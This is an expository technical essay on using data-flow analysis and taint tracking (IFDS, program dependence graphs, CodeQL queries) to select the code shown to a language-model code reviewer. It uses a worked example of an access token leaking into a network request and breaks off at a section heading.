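# Data-Flow and Taint Tracking as a Way to Choose What a Code Reviewer Reads

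## How a model reviewer is given code to read

In code review, someone other than the author reads a change to a program before the project accepts it. The reviewer starts with the diff, which lists the lines the change adds and removes, and looks up whatever else they need to judge those lines. Many projects now give part of this work to a large language model. The model receives a prompt containing the diff and some additional code, which must be selected beforehand, and writes comments or a verdict.

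Most systems choose code that resembles the change. A system can instead use data-flow analysis, an older family of methods from compilers and security tools, which follows a value from where the program produces it to where the program uses it. Taint tracking, a type of data-flow analysis, keeps following the value after the program transforms it, for example by joining it to a string or encoding it. A review system built on these methods picks the code that exchanges values with the change, and examines most closely the values that reach the network, files, other processes or credentials.

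### Why the reviewer sees only part of the code

A reviewer often needs only the diff. In *AACR-Bench*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026) collected 1,505 review comments on 200 changes and had engineers mark how much code each comment required. The diff was enough for 754 of them, 518 needed the rest of the same file, and 233, about 15%, needed other files or the description of the change. *Improving LLM-Based Go Code Review through Issue-List Generation and Context Augmentation* (2026) gives examples of what the diff lacks, such as the definition of something the change uses or a comparable implementation in another file that the same change touches. The 15% is a modest share, but it includes comments on any behaviour that someone has spread over several files.

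Many projects are too large for a model to read in full. *A.S.E 2.0* (Yu, Fan and colleagues, 2026) measured 51 open-source projects and found a median of 86,000 lines, or 1.1 million tokens (the word fragments in which models count text). Only 6% of the projects fit into a context window of 128,000 tokens. Windows have since grown, and OpenAI's specification page *GPT-6 Astra* lists a maximum input of 922,000 tokens for that model. The median project still slightly exceeds this limit, and the largest projects far exceed it. *Leveraging Code Slicing for LLMs-based Malicious NPM Package Detection* (Nguyen, Ho and colleagues, 2025) reports packages of up to 15.8 million tokens on npm, the main registry for JavaScript code.

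Caching weakens the cost argument for showing a reviewer only part of a project. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* page quotes $8 per million input tokens, so reading the median project once costs about $9, which is a lot for a three-line change. Cached text costs $0.20 per million tokens, so each repeated reading costs about 22 cents.

The other reason is that long inputs can make it harder for a model to use the relevant parts. The best models have now nearly solved plain recall from long text. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scores 100% between 256,000 and 512,000 tokens, and 96.3% between 512,000 and a million, on a test that hides eight near-identical items in a long conversation. Relating pieces of code to one another is harder than recalling single facts. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes a 2025 benchmark of nine models on which performance fell substantially beyond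 32,000 tokens, although their advertised context windows ranged from 128,000 to a million. The models were weakest at understanding how units of code relate to one another. A unit is a piece of code that a system stores or retrieves as one item, such as a function, a file or a package. Those models are now old, and the threshold has very likely moved.

The kind of text surrounding the evidence seems to matter more than its length. Liu (2026), in *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*, hid one sentence containing a secret code in texts of up to 32,000 tokens. With neutral filler, a model of 1.5 billion parameters found the code 96% to 100% of the time. When the filler was sentences in the same form, some of which gave a different code for the same item, accuracy fell to between 11% and 21%. This happens because attention divides a fixed total among all the tokens in the input and gives exponentially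 more to those that match well. A thousand poor matches take almost none of that total, but a handful of near-copies can halve the evidence's share. Nearly all of the drop came from sentences that contradicted the evidence, rather than those that shared only its form. The result should therefore be applied to source code with caution, because most of the near-copies in a repository (old versions, tests, sibling functions) do not contradict one another, and Liu tested only small models on a single artificial task.

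*SWE-PRBench* (Kumar, 2026) tested eight models on reviewing 350 code changes. All eight caught fewer of the problems that human reviewers had raised when the prompt included more context than the diff and a summary. Kumar attributes this to dilution in long contexts, but the prompts were only 2,000 to 2,500 tokens, so the results are little evidence about the effect of length. They do suggest that even a small amount of extra code can make reviews worse.

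A reviewer that works as an agent, searching the repository with its own tools, must still choose what to read. Yu and colleagues logged 1,305 runs in which coding agents wrote security-sensitive functions. Of the agents' search queries, 71% named something functional, such as a file format, and 9% named a security concept. The agents came across the project's relevant safeguard in only 27% to 36% of runs. These agents were writing code, and a reviewer told to look for problems might search differently.

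### Similarity retrieval

Similarity retrieval splits the repository into units, then chooses those whose words or embeddings resemble a query, usually the code under review. *Do Not Treat Code as Natural Language* (Le-Anh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) describes the common practice as taking fixed blocks of, say, 20 lines with a sliding window. These blocks can split a function, so some systems cut at function boundaries instead.

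Next the system builds an index. A word index usually scores units with a formula called BM25, which for a query *q* and a unit *d* is

$$\mathrm{BM25}(q,d)=\sum_{t\in q}\mathrm{IDF}(t)\cdot\frac{f(t,d)\,(k_1+1)}{f(t,d)+k_1\left(1-b+b\,\frac{|d|}{\mathrm{avgdl}}\right)}$$

Here *f(t,d)* is the number of times the word *t* occurs in the unit, and IDF(*t*) is large for words that few units contain. The constant *k₁*, typically between 1.2 and 2.0, limits how much repeating a word adds to the score. The constant *b*, between 0 and 1, sets how heavily the formula penalises units longer than the average length, avgdl. A rare function name that appears in both the query and the unit therefore raises the score far more than a word like "return", which adds almost nothing.

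The alternative is an embedding index. A neural network turns each unit into a vector, a long list of numbers, so that pieces of code with similar content get vectors that point in similar directions. The score is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors:

$$\mathrm{cos}(q,d)=\frac{q\cdot d}{\lVert q\rVert\,\lVert d\rVert}$$

This can match two functions that do the same job under different names, which BM25 cannot.

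When a change arrives, the system forms a query from the changed lines and perhaps the code around them, scores every unit against it, and keeps as many of the highest-scoring units as the budget allows. The budgets are small. Zhang and colleagues kept three units per query, and Yu and colleagues capped the retrieved code at 8,000 tokens.

Similarity retrieval needs no working build, handles any programming language, and finds examples. Le-Anh and colleagues argue mostly against it, but they still use BM25 as half of their own retriever because similar code shows how a project normally calls its functions. Similar code can also expose an omission. In an example from Yu and colleagues, the GIF reader in the image library libjpeg-turbo failed to reject images of zero width. Similarity retrieval found the reader for another format, Targa, which had the check, and the model copied it.

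That worked because the sibling happened to be sound. In another of their cases, from the medical-records system OpenEMR, a page needed a permission check that appeared only in a file with a different purpose. Similarity retrieval favoured the pages that looked most like the one needing the check, and those pages had no check. Yu and colleagues think this pattern is general, because a query built from the code describes what the code does, while the rule that constrains it is usually written elsewhere, in different words.

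Neither formula above has a term for whether one unit calls another or passes it a value. Resemblance and causal connection overlap, since code that works together often shares names, but the overlap is loose. Le-Anh and colleagues found that BM25 and an embedding model each left out 40% to 60% of the functions, classes and variables that a target function depended on. *Effective and Efficient Context Retrieval via Partial Dependency Graph* (2026) traces one such miss. The target needed a small helper called `normpath`, and a retriever that kept the five most similar snippets left it out, because the fifth already scored 0.792 and the helper fell below that. (A retriever that followed a code graph by fixed import rules missed it too, so structure alone is no guarantee.)

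These figures come from code generation, where the query describes a function that doesn't exist yet. A reviewer's query is better in one respect, because the finished code names the functions it calls. However, it doesn't identify its callers, which determine where its results go.

### A token, a record and a report

A small program with three modules illustrates the remaining terms. The first module reads an access token from the environment, the set of named values that the operating system passes to a program when it starts. The second builds a record of a finished job, and the third sends reports to a remote host. The change under review adds one line to the second module.

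```python
# settings.py
def load_token():
    return os.environ["ACCESS_TOKEN"]

# records.py
def build_record(job):
    return {
        "job": job.name,
        "status": job.status,
        "token": load_token(),      # the added line
    }

# reporting.py
def send_report(job, url):
    if job.finished:
        record = build_record(job)
        requests.post(url, json=record)
```

A source is a place where a value of interest enters the traced flow, such as a read of a credential or of user input. A sink is an operation where it matters if such a value arrives, such as a network request, a file write or a command execution. Here the source is the read of `ACCESS_TOKEN` and the sink is `requests.post`. Nguyen and colleagues, whose system looks for malicious packages, list the JavaScript equivalents `process.env` as a source and `http.post` as a sink.

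The taint path is the sequence of steps that takes the value from source to sink. `load_token` returns the token, `build_record` places it in a record, and `send_report` passes the record to `requests.post`, which converts it to text and sends it. The token changes form twice, first becoming a field of a larger object and then part of a string, so an analysis that followed only exact copies would lose track of it.

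A guard is code that checks or cleans a value, or decides whether a sensitive operation may run. The line `if job.finished` is a limited guard because it controls when a report goes out but doesn't check its contents. A line that deleted the token from the record before sending would also be a guard and would make the change harmless.

The call graph shows which functions may call which others. In this program, `send_report` calls `build_record`, and the change makes `build_record` call `load_token`. A capability is a privileged operation that code can reach, such as network access or starting a process. Before the change, `build_record` had no capabilities, and now it can reach a credential. The program as a whole has gained no new capability, because it could already read the token and use the network.

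A slice is the part of a program that can affect a chosen point (a backward slice) or be affected by it (a forward slice). The backward slice from `requests.post` contains all three functions and whatever supplies `job` and `url`. The forward slice from the point where the program reads the token contains the same three functions and any other code that uses the token, such as code that logs in with it.

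Suppose these functions are in a repository of several thousand, and the retriever keeps five units. The query is `build_record` with its new line. The tests for `build_record` would probably score highest, since they repeat its name and its fields. Other functions that build records would also score well, as would `load_token`, whose rare name appears in the added line. `send_report` also mentions `build_record` and might be retrieved in a small project, but in a larger one it would be ranked against every test and every other caller. Many programs also put a queue or a scheduler between the code that builds a record and the code that sends it, so the two may share no rare word. This context would show the reviewer that a token now enters a record and allow a comparison with similar records, but it would not show whether the record ever leaves the machine.

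Tracing the value from the added line back to its source and forward to its sink returns the three functions the token passes through, in order, and the condition in `send_report`. The result is about a dozen lines, ending at a network call. It leaves out the tests and the other record builders, which loses some context. If every record in the project carried a token because the remote host required one, the other builders would show it.

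### When the author may be the adversary

The added line could be a mistake. Perhaps a developer wanted the receiving server to recognise the sender and put the token in the wrong place. It could also be theft, and the code would be the same.

The attacker considered here can write code for a project and spreads one harmful behaviour over units that each look ordinary. The attacker might be an employee, the maintainer of a package that the project depends on, or an outsider with a stolen account. In the example, one function reads a token, another builds a record and a third sends reports. A normal program contains functions like these, and only the combination does harm. Nguyen and colleagues point out that when malicious logic is scattered over a codebase, a model with a limited context window cannot assess it from any single portion of the code.

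*RogueOne* (Sofaer, David and colleagues, 2024) uses the term "rogue update" for a malicious update to an established package. Its main example is event-stream, an npm package that 4,000 others depended on. The package's developer had stopped maintaining it and handed it to a new contributor, who added a feature through a new dependency that contained a malicious file. The attack went unnoticed for a month and 8 million downloads, and it let the attackers steal from users of a Bitcoin wallet. The paper explains its method with a small example much like the one above, in which a one-line update sends a secret from the environment to a public storage service.

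Accidental vulnerabilities are a different problem from planted behaviour, though the tools overlap. In an accidental vulnerability, an outsider's input reaches an operation that the author failed to protect. The author would like the flaw found and has no reason to choose misleading names. Sofaer and colleagues exclude such flaws from their threat model, while vulnerability research tends to exclude planted ones. *Code-Augur* (2026) describes an agent that reports a vulnerability only after generating an input that triggers it, and states that its evaluation did not include an attacker who can edit the source and plant a back door. Planted behaviour may have no such input, because the program is doing what its author intended. A good score at finding accidental flaws is therefore weak evidence of an ability to find planted ones.

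A hostile author also controls the names, the comments and how the code is divided into units, and similarity retrieval relies entirely on these. Models rely on names too. When Yu and colleagues gave safeguard functions neutral names throughout a repository, the share of model-written code that was secure fell by 3.1 percentage points. Data flow is harder to disguise, because a stolen token still has to reach the thief. Sofaer and colleagues build on this point, arguing that a rogue update must change some data flow in the package to add its malicious function. They assume that the payload acts on the outside world through some system operation, and they set aside sabotage such as denial of service. Even if the flow exists, an analyser may still miss it.

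### Three places where a review can fail

If a reviewer approves the change to `build_record`, the fault may lie in any of three places, each corresponding to a question about the system.

- Does the tracer find the path? It may not know that `requests.post` is a sink, or may lose the token when it enters the record.
- Does the context contain the path? The tracer may report it among hundreds of others, and the step that trims the results to the budget may drop `send_report`.
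- Does the reviewer judge it correctly? The model may have all three functions in front of it and take the token for a normal part of a report.

For cases that the reviewer can catch only by way of the path, the chances multiply:

$$P(\text{caught})=P(\text{found})\times P(\text{in context}\mid\text{found})\times P(\text{judged correctly}\mid\text{in context})$$

If three stages have invented success rates of 0.8, 0.9 and 0.7, the system catches about half of the cases, although no stage looks bad by itself. A system with rates of 0.5, 1 and 1 catches about the same share but needs quite different repairs.

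The last factor deserves as much suspicion as the others. *RepoReasoner* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gave seven models exactly the files that a test function used and asked them to predict the value that the test expected. The best model, DeepSeek-R1, was right 69.1% of the time. Of the runs by Yu and colleagues in which the agent had seen the relevant safeguard, 41% ended with code that did not use it. The exact figures will not transfer to code review, because neither task is code review and stronger models have come out since both experiments.

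Two extra runs help show whether a failure comes from the tracing or from the reviewer's judgment. The first gives the reviewer only the diff, because a model may object to a token in a record without knowing where the record goes, and such objections should not be attributed to the tracer. The second gives the reviewer the complete path, assembled by hand. The difference between the two failure rates is the most that better tracing could add for that reviewer. If the second run fails as often as the first, the problem is the reviewer's judgment.

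## How data flow is traced through a codebase

A tracer builds a graph from the program and applies rules to search it, and both the graph and the rules affect whether it finds the token's path. Most tracers use static analysis, which means they read the source code without running it. They parse the files, work out the order in which statements can run and the values that pass between them, connect each call to the function it runs, and then search for paths.

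### From source text to a graph

Parsing turns each file into an abstract syntax tree, in which a function contains its statements and a statement contains its expressions. For `send_report`, the tree places the assignment to `record` and the call to `requests.post` inside the `if`. The tree records the code's structure as written, but not where values go.

A control-flow graph adds the order of execution. Each statement or condition is a node, with an edge to each node that may run next. The node for `if job.finished` has two outgoing edges, one to the assignment and one to the end of the function.

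The tool derives two kinds of dependence from this graph. *CausalRepair* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) defines both for a system that repairs bugs. A statement has a data dependence on an earlier one if it uses a variable that the earlier one sets and nothing resets the variable in between. It has a control dependence on a condition if the condition's outcome determines whether the statement runs. The call to `requests.post` has a data dependence on the assignment to `record` and a control dependence on the `if`.

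A program dependence graph has a function's statements and conditions as its nodes and the data and control dependences between them as its edges. Ferrante, Ottenstein and Warren proposed it for compilers in *The Program Dependence Graph and Its Use in Optimization*, but it also makes slicing easy. Reps explains in *Program Analysis via Graph Reachability* that the backward slice from a node is every node that has a path to it, and an ordinary graph search finds these nodes in time proportional to the size of the graph.

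To trace data beyond one function, the tool must find the function that each call refers to. For `build_record(job)`, it follows an import to `records.py`. If a program chooses the function while running, for example by looking it up in a table, the tool adds an edge to every candidate it can identify.

It can then join the functions' graphs into a system dependence graph. *Security Slicing for Auditing Common Injection Vulnerabilities*, by Thomé, Shar and colleagues, describes the usual construction. Each call gets a node for every argument and for the result, and each function gets a node for every parameter and for the return value. Edges connect arguments to parameters and return values to results, so a path leads from the dictionary that `build_record` returns, through the call's result, to the variable `record` in `send_report`. Building the graph can take time proportional to the cube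 of the number of nodes, but each slice afterwards takes only linear time. A review system would therefore do better to update a stored graph than to rebuild it for every change.

Tools differ in how they store the information used to trace data flow. Joern, an open-source analyser, uses a code property graph, which combines the syntax tree, the control-flow graph and the program dependence graph into one graph. The three share their statement nodes, and each node has properties such as its type, name and line number. In one query, a user can find all calls named `post`, move to their arguments through the syntax tree, and then follow data-dependence edges backwards.

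CodeQL, GitHub's analysis engine, keeps its facts in a relational database instead. Froh, Gobbi and Kinder (2023), in *Differential Static Analysis for Detecting Malicious Updates to Open Source Packages*, explain that a separate extractor for each programming language fills the tables with the syntax tree, the control flow and the data flow. Queries come afterwards, so one database can answer many questions. Their language, QL, is a dialect of Datalog, a logic language in which a rule may refer to itself. Two Datalog rules are enough to define reachability:

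```
flow(X, Y) :- edge(X, Y).
flow(X, Y) :- edge(X, Z), flow(Z, Y).
```

A value flows from X to Y if an edge leads from X to Y, or if an edge leads from X to some Z and the value flows from Z to Y. The engine applies these two rules until they produce no new flows.

According to GitHub's *About data flow analysis*, the nodes in CodeQL's data-flow graph represent program elements that carry values at runtime. An expression has a node but an `if` statement does not, so a path through the graph shows a reviewer where a value goes but not the conditions under which it goes there. A program dependence graph also includes those conditions.

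### Why calls and returns must match

In an ordinary graph, *t* is reachable from *s* if some sequence of edges leads from *s* to *t*. In a graph of a program, that definition admits paths that no run could take:

```python
def trim(text):
    return text.strip()

log_in(trim(load_token()))                # call 1
requests.post(url, data=trim(job.name))   # call 2
```

The graph has an edge from each call into `trim` and an edge from `trim` back to each call, so a plain search can follow the token into `trim` from call 1, return to call 2, and report that the token reaches the network. In a similar example from Reps, a program uses one `add` function for both a running sum and a loop counter. A slice that ignores which call it came from wrongly lists the line that sets the sum to zero as a cause of the counter's final value.

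The remedy is to label the edges. The edge that enters a function from call *i* gets an opening bracket $(_i$, the edge that returns to call *i* gets the closing bracket $)_i$, and every other edge gets the letter *e*. A path then spells a word, and a grammar determines which words to accept:

$$\begin{aligned}\textit{matched}&\to \textit{matched}\ \textit{matched}\ \mid\ (_i\ \textit{matched}\ )_i\ \mid\ e\ \mid\ \varepsilon\\ \textit{realizable}&\to \textit{matched}\ \textit{realizable}\ \mid\ (_i\ \textit{realizable}\ \mid\ \varepsilon\end{aligned}$$

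Here ε is the empty word. A realizable path may contain calls that have not returned yet, but every return must go back to the call that entered the function. The false path above contains $(_1$ followed by $)_2$, so the search discards it.

This grammar suits paths that begin at the program's entry point. The token's path begins inside `load_token`, which returns to `build_record`, which returns to `send_report`, so its word has two closing brackets and no opening ones. For slices, Reps therefore allows a run of unmatched returns before the realizable part:

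$$\begin{aligned}\textit{returns}&\to \textit{returns}\ \textit{matched}\ \mid\ \textit{returns}\ )_i\ \mid\ \varepsilon\\ \textit{slice}&\to \textit{returns}\ \textit{realizable}\end{aligned}$$

With *L* as the set of accepted words, reachability across functions becomes

$$\mathrm{Reach}_L(s)=\{\,t \mid \text{some path from } s \text{ to } t \text{ spells a word in } L\,\}$$

A forward search fixes *s* and looks for every *t*, and a backward search fixes *t* and looks for every *s*.

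How much it helps to match calls with returns depends on the program. In *Precise Interprocedural Dataflow Analysis via Graph Reachability*, Reps, Horwitz and Sagiv searched four C programs for variables that might be used before they had a value. In a 1,224-line parser, a search that accepted any path gave 127 warnings, and one that matched calls with returns gave 11. In a 2,388-line program, the figures were 775 and 767. The programs are small and the study dates from 1995, but the parser result shows that, without matching, most of the warnings a reviewer gets could come from impossible paths.

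### A worklist algorithm with function summaries

The same paper gives the algorithm that has become the standard starting point for this kind of search. It is called IFDS, after the interprocedural, finite, distributive, subset problems it solves.

The algorithm works with facts such as "`record` holds the token". It pairs each program point *n* with each fact *d*, and a realizable path to the pair (*n*, *d*) means that the fact may hold there. A special fact, 0, always holds. A source is an edge from 0 to a new fact. For example, once `load_token` has read the environment, an edge leads from 0 to "the return value holds the token", because that fact depends on no earlier one. An assignment has an edge from the fact about the variable it reads to the fact about the variable it writes. Cleaning or overwriting a value removes the edge that would carry the fact forward.

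For the search to follow each fact separately, the set of facts must be finite and the effect *f* of each statement must be distributive, which means that $f(A\cup B)=f(A)\cup f(B)$ for any sets of facts *A* and *B*. Taint usually meets these conditions because one tainted input is enough to taint the output. A rule such as "report a request only if it contains both the token and the user's address" does not meet them, so a system would have to check it afterwards by comparing results.

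In the pseudocode below, an entry `(s, d1) -> (n, d2)` means that if `d1` holds at `s`, the start of a function, then `d2` may hold at the point `n` inside it.

```
add(entry):
    if entry is new: put it in known and in worklist

add( (start of main, 0) -> (start of main, 0) )

while worklist is not empty:
    remove an entry (s, d1) -> (n, d2)

    if n is a call to function p:
        for each fact d3 that d2 becomes on entry to p:
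            add( (start of p, d3) -> (start of p, d3) )
        for each fact d3 that d2 becomes after the call,
                by bypassing p or through a stored summary:
            add( (s, d1) -> (return point of n, d3) )

    else if n is the exit of its function:
        for each call c to this function:
            for each d4 at c that becomes d1 on entry,
                    and each d5 that d2 becomes on return to c:
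                if (c, d4) -> (return point of c, d5) is not in summaries:
                    put it in summaries
                    for each known entry (s2, d3) -> (c, d4):
                        add( (s2, d3) -> (return point of c, d5) )

    else:
        for each edge from (n, d2) to (m, d3):
            add( (s, d1) -> (m, d3) )
```

The summaries prevent repeated work. After one pass through `build_record`, its summary records that the result holds the token whatever the caller passes in, and that a tainted `job.name` also taints the result. If fifty other functions call `build_record` with the same facts, the search applies the summary at each call instead of analyzing the body again. If the search reached a call before the summary existed, the innermost loop resumes it from that call's return point.

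The summaries also match returns to calls. When the search reaches the end of a function, it finds the calls whose facts could have started this particular entry and continues from each call's return point.

The precise search takes $O(ED^3)$ time in the worst case, where *E* is the number of edges in the combined control-flow graph and *D* is the number of facts. Each program point has up to $D^2$ entries, which pair a fact at the start of the function with a fact at that point, and each entry can produce up to *D* new facts along each edge. A search that ignores matching takes $O(ED^2)$, so the precise search can be slower by a factor of *D*. In the tests by Reps and colleagues, *D* was between 70 and 142, but the precise search was only 1.3 to 3.4 times slower. Most statements leave most facts unchanged, which lowers the bounds for the problem they tested to $O(CD^3+ED^2)$ for the precise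 search and $O(ED)$ for the search that ignores matching, where *C* is the number of calls. These bounds still differ by at least a factor of *D*, which is far more than the measured slowdown.

### Flow, context and field sensitivity

An analysis is flow-sensitive if it respects the order of statements. In the following code the token has gone from `value` by the time the request goes out:

```python
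value = load_token()
log_in(value)
value = job.name
requests.post(url, data=value)
```

A flow-insensitive analysis, as Reps defines it, assumes that any statement can run right after any other, and it would report a leak here. It uses fewer computing resources because it can keep one set of facts for the whole program, whereas a flow-sensitive analysis needs a set for each point in it.

Context sensitivity means keeping the different calls to a function apart, as the brackets do. The obvious way to do this is to analyse each function again for every chain of calls that leads to it, but Reps and colleagues note that an older algorithm of this kind can take exponential time. With summaries, context sensitivity increases the running time by at most the factor of *D* above. *Practical Extensions to the IFDS Algorithm* describes the summary-based method as both context-sensitive and flow-sensitive.

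A field-sensitive analysis tracks each field of an object separately. Without field sensitivity, the whole record counts as tainted once it contains the token, so a function that only prints `record["status"]` would trigger a report. To separate the fields, the analysis attaches an access path, such as `record["token"]`, to each fact. With *f* field names and access paths of up to *k* fields, one variable can produce $1+f+f^2+\dots+f^k$ facts. Ten names and a limit of three allow 1,111 facts, although most of them never occur in practice. The worst-case time grows with the cube of the total number of facts.

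Access paths can be arbitrarily long in some structures, such as a list in which each element contains the next. The set of facts has to be finite, so tools limit the length of the paths. For CodeQL, GitHub's *Module signature Configs::ConfigSig* lists one setting for this limit and another that restricts the tracking of fields through calls with several possible targets. Lowering the second setting speeds up the analysis, and setting it to zero turns field tracking off. If the tool follows a value into a deeply nested object and then loses it, the access-path limit may be the cause, and a reviewer can check by running the query again with a higher limit.

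### Copied values and derived values

Taint tracking adds edges to the plain data-flow graph. In GitHub's example, `y = x + 1`, plain data flow stops at `x`, but taint tracking adds an edge from `x` to `y`.

An HTTP library may expect a token as `"Bearer " + token`. That string is a new value, so plain data flow stops tracking the token there, but taint tracking can follow it into the new string. According to GitHub's *Analyzing data flow in JavaScript and TypeScript*, the taint steps that CodeQL supplies for JavaScript include joining strings, converting to and from JSON, and transforming arrays.

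Each added edge reflects a judgment that the result keeps enough of the original value to matter. For example, a token's length depends on the token but gives very little information about it. An example query in GitHub's *New dataflow API for writing custom CodeQL queries* (2023) follows credentials into log files and stops tracking a value when it becomes a number. This removes many pointless reports, but the query would also stop tracking a credential that was itself a number.

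### A query for the token

A CodeQL query describes a flow in a module with up to four main predicates, which define sources, sinks, barriers and additional steps. The query below adapts one in GitHub's *Analyzing data flow in Python* that follows environment variables into file names. It assumes two invented packages, `privacy` and `packer`. The function `redact` in `privacy` returns a copy of a record without its secrets, and `pack` in `packer` compresses a record.

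```ql
/**
 * @name Environment value sent over the network
 * @kind path-problem
 * @problem.severity warning
 * @id example/environment-to-network
 */

import python
import semmle.python.dataflow.new.DataFlow
import semmle.python.dataflow.new.TaintTracking
import semmle.python.ApiGraphs

module TokenConfig implements DataFlow::ConfigSig {
  predicate isSource(DataFlow::Node source) {
    source = API::moduleImport("os").getMember("environ").getASubscript().asSource()
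  }

  predicate isSink(DataFlow::Node sink) {
    sink = API::moduleImport("requests").getMember("post").getACall().getArgByName("json")
  }

  predicate isBarrier(DataFlow::Node node) {
    node = API::moduleImport("privacy").getMember("redact").getACall()
  }

  predicate isAdditionalFlowStep(DataFlow::Node before, DataFlow::Node after) {
    exists(DataFlow::CallCfgNode call |
      call = API::moduleImport("packer").getMember("pack").getACall() and
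      before = call.getArg(0) and
      after = call
    )
  }
}

module TokenFlow = TaintTracking::Global<TokenConfig>;

import TokenFlow::PathGraph

from TokenFlow::PathNode source, TokenFlow::PathNode sink
where TokenFlow::flowPath(source, sink)
select sink.getNode(), source, sink, "This request contains $@.",
  source.getNode(), "a value from the environment"
```

The source is any value the program reads from `os.environ`, and the sink is the `json` argument of `requests.post`. A real query would need more of both. The line that defines `TokenFlow` selects taint tracking, and replacing `TaintTracking` with `DataFlow` there would restrict the search to unchanged values. Older queries, including the example that Froh and colleagues published, define a class instead of this module, a form GitHub has since deprecated.

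Run on the program after the change, the query should return one path:

1. `os.environ["ACCESS_TOKEN"]` in `settings.py`, the source.
2. The call `load_token()` in `records.py`, where the return value arrives.
3. The dictionary in `build_record`, which now holds the token under the key `"token"`.
4. The call `build_record(job)` in `reporting.py`, where the dictionary arrives with the token still under that key.
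5. The variable `record` as the `json` argument of `requests.post`, the sink.

Between the third and fifth steps, the tool tracks part of the dictionary, but the sink is the whole dictionary. Taint tracking handles this with an implicit read, which treats a container that reaches a sink as tainted if something inside it is tainted. CodeQL may leave out intermediate nodes when it displays a path, and the `neverSkip` predicate keeps the ones a query needs. Before the change, the query finds nothing because `build_record` doesn't yet call `load_token`.

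The condition `if job.finished` is not a step on the path. Thomé and colleagues criticise taint reports for leaving out conditions, since programs often do their checking there, and an auditor who cannot see them cannot tell a guarded flow from an unguarded one. A review system can make up for this by including each function on the path in full, or by adding the control dependences.

The barrier and the additional step have no effect on this program, but they would affect slightly different ones. If `send_report` passed the record through `redact` and sent the result, the barrier would remove that result from the graph and the path would disappear. If `send_report` instead passed the record through `pack`, and CodeQL had neither the source code nor a description of `pack`, the path would break there without the additional step.

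Marking `redact` as a barrier means trusting it to remove tokens, because the query never checks that it does. A faulty or hostile version would hide real leaks from the results. The sign of this is a report that disappears after a change to the cleaning function itself, so someone should read every such change in full. Configuration changes need the same review. InfoQ's *GitHub Enhances CodeQL with Declarative Security Modeling for Faster, More Flexible Analysis* (2026) reports that teams can now declare their own cleaning and checking functions in a YAML file without writing a query. An edit to that file can therefore also remove a report.

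### Backward from a sink or forward from a change

A backward search from `requests.post` finds everything that can influence the request. In a large service with hundreds of requests, most of what these searches find is unrelated to the change under review. However, the system can compute the backward slices in advance and look up which contain the changed lines. If the search also follows control dependences, it finds changes that affect only a condition, such as a weaker permission check.

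A forward search from the changed line covers only what the change can affect, which is usually much less. It shows that the new dictionary entry ends up in a network request, but not where the value came from, so the system must also search backwards from that line to find the read of `ACCESS_TOKEN`.

When the source and the sink are both known, the system can intersect the two directions. Thomé and colleagues call the result a chop:

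$$\mathrm{chop}(I,k)=\mathrm{backward}(k)\cap\mathrm{forward}(I)$$

where *I* is the set of sources and *k* is the sink. For the token this leaves the functions it passes through and drops, for example, the code that supplies `url`.

A system built for speed can miss the change in the example because it is in the middle of the path. CodeQL has a mode for reviewing changes that keeps only the sources and sinks that may belong to a path that starts or ends in the changed lines. Here the source is in `settings.py`, the sink is in `reporting.py`, and the author changed only `records.py`. Based on GitHub's documentation, the mode would filter this path out. Running the query on the whole program and keeping every path with a step in the changed lines avoids the problem but requires a full analysis.

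Another remedy is to run two searches, one with the changed line as the sink and one with it as the source, and then join the two halves. The joined path may be impossible, because the first half may enter the changed function from one call and the second half may return to another. The system has to check again that the call and return brackets match over the whole path.

Deleted lines need separate treatment because they have no node in the new version of the program. If a change removes the call to `redact`, a forward search has no line to start from. The path shows up only in a search from the sources or sinks, or in a comparison of the results before and after the change.

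### Why some paths are false and others are missing

No tool can report exactly the paths that could occur in every program. Suppose `send_report` sent the token only after a long computation finished. To determine whether the path is real, the tool would have to determine whether the computation ever finishes, and no algorithm can do that for every program. Matching calls with returns removes one kind of impossible path, but Reps notes that some of the remaining "realizable" paths may be impossible too. A tool designed to miss no flows must therefore over-approximate, reporting some flows that never happen.

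The false paths bring in irrelevant code. Wu and colleagues describe a bug in a Java text library in which a search used the full capacity of the buffer as its limit instead of the length of the text, so it could still find characters that had been deleted. The context gathered by static analysis included the one statement that shortened the text, along with unrelated definitions that obscured it. They instead use dynamic slicing, which runs a failing test and keeps only the statements that contributed to the failure. This works for a bug that a test has already exposed, but planted code may act only under conditions that no test creates. Froh and colleagues mention that the attack on event-stream was hard to detect because it acted only under specific circumstances.

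Missing paths have more practical causes. GitHub lists library functions whose source code the tool doesn't have, calls whose target is known only at run time, multiple names for the same object, and the size of the graph. Tools lose some real paths because they don't assume the worst in these cases. If a tool assumed that every unknown function might send any of its arguments over the network, it would find a path from nearly every value to the outside world in a program with a few dozen libraries, and the reviewer would have to read everything.

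A tool both misses real paths and reports false ones, and its developers keep adjusting the balance. The release notes for GitHub's *CodeQL 2.24.0* (2026) include two such changes for Rust alone. CodeQL now treats the fields of a tainted value as tainted too, which adds paths. It also resolves certain calls more precisely, which removes false paths. Upgrading the tool can therefore change the results for the same code, so a system that compares results over time should record the version it used.

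When a query returns nothing, the user can find out how far the search got. In *Partial Flow in CodeQL With ConfigSig*, aegilops explains how to modify a query to show partial paths, either forward from the sources or backward from the sinks. If the forward search follows the token to `pack(record)` and the backward search from `requests.post` stops at the result of `pack(record)`, the missing edge is the one through `pack`.

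## Choosing the sources and sensitive sinks

The query for the token worked because it specified `os.environ` as a source and the `json` argument of `requests.post` as a sink. If `send_report` had used another HTTP library, the same query would have returned nothing, no matter how good the data-flow graph was. A tracer reports only flows between the sources and sinks in its specification, so someone has to choose them.

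*IRIS* (Li, Dutta and Naik, 2024) describes a vulnerability that CodeQL missed in cron-utils, a Java library of about 13,000 lines. The library's `isValid` function accepted a string from the user. If the string failed to parse, the library put it into an error message and passed the message to `buildConstraintViolationWithTemplate`, a function in Java's validation library that evaluates any expressions in the text. An attacker could therefore run commands on the server. CodeQL missed the flaw because it had specifications for more than 360 popular Java library modules, but not the ones it needed here.

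An entry has to be exact. In IRIS it has three parts: the kind of program element, the function's full identity, and its role. The entry

$$\langle \text{Argument},\ (\texttt{java.lang},\ \texttt{Runtime},\ \texttt{exec},\ (\texttt{String[]}),\ 0),\ \text{Sink}\rangle$$

makes the first argument of `Runtime.exec` a sink. The other roles are source, taint propagator and sanitizer, and the last two correspond to the additional steps and barriers of a CodeQL query.

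### Lists for vulnerabilities and lists for malicious code

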